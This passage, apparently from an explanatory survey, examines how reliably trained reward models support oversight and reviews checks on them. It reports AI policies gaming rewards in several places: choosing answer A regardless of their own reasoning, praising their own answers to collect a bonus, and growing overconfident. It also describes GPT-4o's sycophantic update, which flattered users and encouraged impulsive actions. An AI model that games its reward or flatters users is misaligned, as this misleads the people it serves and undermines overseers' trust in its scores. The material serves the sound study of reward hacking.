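If two training runs of the reward model gave this pair margins of 0.1 and −0.1, their optimal policies at $\beta=0.05$ would choose the first response 88% and 12% of the time. Short policy training may not reach these probabilities, because such a small margin produces a small gradient. The longer the policy trains, or the more the developer amplifies the scores, the more the policy's behaviour depends on differences that the reward model may have learned by chance.

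## How far can oversight rely on a trained reward model?

A developer can rely on a reward model only as far as independent checks support its scores, because a policy can score highly by exploiting a flaw in the reward model as well as by improving. A developer can run five checks: measure accuracy on held-out pairs, score deliberately altered responses, compare reward models trained with different seeds, train a new policy against the reward model, and collect new human judgements of that policy's outputs. The first three don't require training a policy, but a reward model can pass all three and still produce a bad policy when used for training.

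### Held-out accuracy

Held-out accuracy is the easiest check to run, since the developer only has to set aside some labelled pairs and score them. It detects overfitting and failed training runs but misses errors on responses unlike the held-out ones, and it doesn't measure the size of the margins.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well this check predicts policy quality. In one experiment it describes, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, optimised a policy against each, and judged each policy with the other reward models. The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy produced substantially different policies. In another experiment, extra training changed a reward model's accuracy by at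 most one point, yet people found the resulting policy significantly more useful (57.8% against 50.9%). Low accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that the model will produce a good policy.

### Scores on altered responses

A more targeted check is to change one feature of a response, such as its formatting, while keeping the content the same. If the score changes a lot, the reward model relies on that feature.

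Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. The auditors rewrote responses without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with the verdicts of a stronger language model. Of the 17 features tested, 10 raised the reward model's score but made the stronger model's verdict less favourable. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

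The check takes little computation, but someone has to think of each feature and confirm that the rewrite did not change the answer's quality. It misses any feature nobody tests. It also cannot show which flaws matter in practice, and the auditors caution that a policy may never learn to exploit a bias they found.

### Correcting shortcuts during training

Altered responses can also guide the training of the reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to preference pairs whose margin depends on surface features. Before training, they use fixed rules to make altered versions of each chosen response, for example with plainer formatting or less wordy phrasing. During training, they measure how much each alteration changes the current model's margin:

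$$s=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k|+\mu\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf 1[m_k<0],\qquad w=\max(0.1,\;1-s).$$

Here $m$ is the original margin, $m_k$ is the margin with the $k$-th altered version, and $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for alterations that reverse the preference. The weight $w$ multiplies the pair's Bradley–Terry loss. If removing the formatting lowers a margin from 0.8 to 0.5, the pair gets a weight of 0.7. If it lowers the margin to −0.2, the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1.

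The weights have to be updated as the model changes. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model on RM-Bench.

| When the sensitivity $s$ is measured | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (plain loss) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Throughout training | 50.0 | 73.1 |

Measuring sensitivity before training gave worse results than not measuring it. Liu and colleagues explain that the model has not yet formed its shortcuts, so weights based on this measurement suppress useful pairs and fail to suppress harmful ones. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full method raised accuracy on hard pairs from 49.8% to 54.4%.

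These gains are real but limited, since 50% on the hard pairs is no better than guessing. Part of the gain may also come simply from slower training on pairs with wide margins, which could help even if the alterations were poorly chosen. DynaCF has this effect because its formula measures sensitivity in units of margin, so if all of a model's scores double, $s$ roughly doubles and the weights fall. A comparison with a method that only limits margins would show how much the alterations contribute. The main experiments also measure only benchmark accuracy, so they do not show whether a policy trained on these scores would behave better or would find a feature that the rules don't alter.

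### Agreement between seeds

Training the same reward model with several random seeds shows which scores the data left undetermined, because those scores vary between runs. The compute required grows with the number of runs, and the comparison can't detect errors that all the runs share. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles in which every reward model scored lists too highly.

Seeds matter for the policy as well. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) studied a reward that was correct on every training example. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, so a policy could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained ten language models from three families, using up to three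 seeds, and tested them on 135 new questions with the correct answers in random positions.

Many of the smaller models learned to choose answer A. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters chose it on about 99% of test questions and got 26% right, compared with 67% after training on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. The shortcut's timing and strength varied with the model and the seed, so one clean run is weak evidence about how another will go.

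The affected models kept at least some of their ability. In 29% of its test responses, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the correct number in its written reasoning but still selected a wrong option. After training on shuffled answers, this happened in 0.2% of responses.

Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled answers. Some recovered, but others kept part of the shortcut. On 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A about 84% of the time. The reward came from a program that checked the selected option, so the study concerns how policies learn shortcuts rather than how reward models are trained. The case is also extreme, because real preference data rarely contains a feature that predicts every label.

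### Training a fresh policy

Training a new policy on the reward model's scores is the most direct way to find out which flaws optimisation will exploit. It can also expose the relearning failures that McKinney and colleagues found. A small policy with low-rank adapters can train on a single rented processor, but it may miss flaws that a more capable policy would find.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test bed that shows how much the result of such a run can vary. In rubric scoring, a language model grades each response against written criteria. One judge gave this score, and a second added 0.5 whenever a response contained a chosen feature. Wang and colleagues recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the policy began to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

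The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, and rewarded one of four features with a bonus in each run. The table gives the training step at which exploitation began, defined as the point where the bonus had clearly raised the average score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

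| Rewarded feature | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Never | 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | Never |

The policy found the bonus for blessings within 68 steps on medical questions but never on the instruction-following task. A trial run of 300 steps would not have revealed five of the eight biases: the two that the policy never found, the two for self-praise, and the format bonus on VerInstruct, which it had not quite begun to exploit by then. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never found those two biases because the rewarded features were rare in those tasks, and that longer training might have uncovered them.

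The policy usually found features sooner if they already tended to appear in good responses. During the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only a little over half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, so learning the task initially discouraged self-praise. The policy's abilities also mattered. When asked directly, it produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and it exploited the format bonus more slowly after discovering it. A stronger policy might therefore exploit a bias that a weak test policy does not.

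Both judges were prompted language models and the biases were deliberately simple, so the step counts do not transfer to trained reward models. The times still varied widely, which is a reason not to rely on short trials. Reading the training logs can help and takes little extra effort. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the responses and total scores from the six runs with exploitation, and the agent's best version located the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of them. The test included no runs without exploitation, so it does not measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

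### When fixing one bias creates another

A fresh policy is especially useful after a developer has corrected a known bias, because the correction can lead the policy to exploit a different feature. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

One experiment trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for 600 steps on scores from a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens to discourage long answers. It used three values of $\lambda$, with four seeds for each, and then tested the trained policies on other tasks.

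| Measurement | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean confidence stated in those answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But on open questions the policy became less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left both measures almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy gave up a correct answer when a user questioned it, did not change significantly.

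The evidence that the policy exploited confidence is weaker. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues argue that reward models score confident wording higher and that a length penalty removes hedges, but they did not test whether confidence raised the scores of these policies. They used one reward model and one policy, and results varied so much across the four seeds that the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment does show that a successful correction for length can hide serious harm elsewhere.

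They also re-tested two published corrections for length on five reward models. One reduced the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on a set of chat prompts. But best-of-$n$ compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts this correction left three of the models with a stronger correlation than before, now in favour of short responses. The other correction, by some of the same researchers, reduced the within-prompt correlation for all five models and improved the selected responses for four of them. Corrections can therefore work, but a developer using best-of-$n$ has to measure the correlation within prompts.

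### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can always tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in the set. For example, suppose each response has a length, a level of confidence and a quality, each with variance 1. The true reward is quality, but the reward model adds up all three. The developer removes length from the sum. The three features are independent in the test set, so the correction appears to improve the reward model.

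The optimal policy under the KL penalty depends on how the features are related in the starting policy's responses. If those are normally distributed, removing length from the reward lowers the average of every feature by its covariance with length, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, three starting policies give three different outcomes:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
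|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and test set, so any test-set score is also the same. In the second row, longer responses tend to be less confident, and the policy becomes more confident once length stops earning reward.

The paper's definition of substitution is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes any change in another unwanted feature, even a reduction. In the original proof, confidence falls in the harmful case. Reversing one correlation, as in the table, gives the more worrying case, in which confidence rises, and the argument still holds.

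The result depends on the test responses coming from a different distribution than the starting policy's. If the developer samples the test set from the starting policy, they can estimate the outcome of training without running it by reweighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. As with importance weighting, this estimate becomes unreliable when the policy moves far from its starting point.

The proof suggests a practical check, which is to train or select with both the original and the corrected reward model, then measure quality and several unwanted features in the outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two different starting policies. The check covers only the features that are measured. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution.

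### Fresh human judgement

People reading a policy's outputs can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Another language model is a weaker check because it may share the reward model's biases. In the rubric experiments, the policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct was much worse at following instructions than the policy trained without the bonus, but it scored higher (10.5 against 8.5) on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark judged by a language model.

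The main drawback of human review is the time it takes, and small samples miss rare faults. If reviewers read 300 random responses and find no example of a fault, it could still affect up to 1% of responses, at 95% confidence. Reviewers can also overlook faults that are pleasant to read or that do harm only over many conversations.

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how this check can fail. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

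OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with newer data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

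The new model did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small share of users who trialled it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Human judgements of the model conflicted. Users rated the answers they received, while the testers compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

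Both statements describe a poor choice and weighting of reward signals, not a fault in the step size, the random seed or any other part of the optimisation process. The thumbs-up data may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time, in which case fitting it better would not have prevented the problem.

### Estimation error or misspecification?

Researchers can read the failures of reward models in two ways, which lead to different expectations about oversight.

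On the first view, these problems are estimation errors. The reward model has too few labels, some are wrong, and many are for responses from an outdated policy. Better losses, more data and fresh comparisons should keep reducing the errors. In support, Wolf and colleagues found that the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed over four rounds of new labels, and DynaCF improved accuracy without new labels. Shuffling the answers also repaired some of the models that had learned to choose option A. On this view, a reward model has to be accurate only on responses that the policy can reach, and the KL penalty limits how far the policy can move.

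The second view holds that misspecification will always leave errors for a strong optimiser to find, because a network that compresses human judgement into one score cannot reproduce it everywhere. Correcting one error may lead the policy to exploit another. Supporters can point to the errors that all members of an ensemble share, and to a theorem by Fluri and colleagues, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, that a low average error does not in general guarantee a good policy. They can also cite the scaling experiments, which found that more labels bring slowly diminishing returns.

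Much of the existing evidence fits both views. The length-penalty experiment shows that a correction can do harm, but it doesn't show whether the correction would have been necessary with a reward model trained on better data. Two of the planted biases in the rubric experiments did no damage. This favours the first view if the policy could never have found those biases, but the second view if it would have found them with more training.

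A decisive experiment would keep collecting fresh labels on the latest policy's responses, so that outdated data could not explain the remaining errors. At each stage, the researchers would train one policy on the reward model and another directly on the gold reward, with the same limit on KL divergence. The difference between their gold rewards is the shortfall. Suppose it shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, either towards zero or towards a floor of 0.1:

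| Labels | Shortfall with estimation error only | Shortfall with a floor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 160,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 640,000 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The two curves are hard to tell apart at first, so the experiment needs a wide range of dataset sizes and several seeds. If the shortfall levels off, repeating the experiment with larger reward models would show whether limited model capacity is the cause. Loosening the KL limit would test the claim about strong optimisers. Under the first view, a moderate number of extra labels would restore the policy's performance each time the limit is loosened, while under the second, no number would be enough beyond some point.

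This experiment needs a gold model, but using one makes the first view easier to confirm, because one network may be able to imitate another more closely than it can imitate people. To repeat the experiment with human judgement, experts would need enough time with a sample of outputs to check facts and consider the effects of a whole conversation. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, which is too few to distinguish a floor from slow progress.
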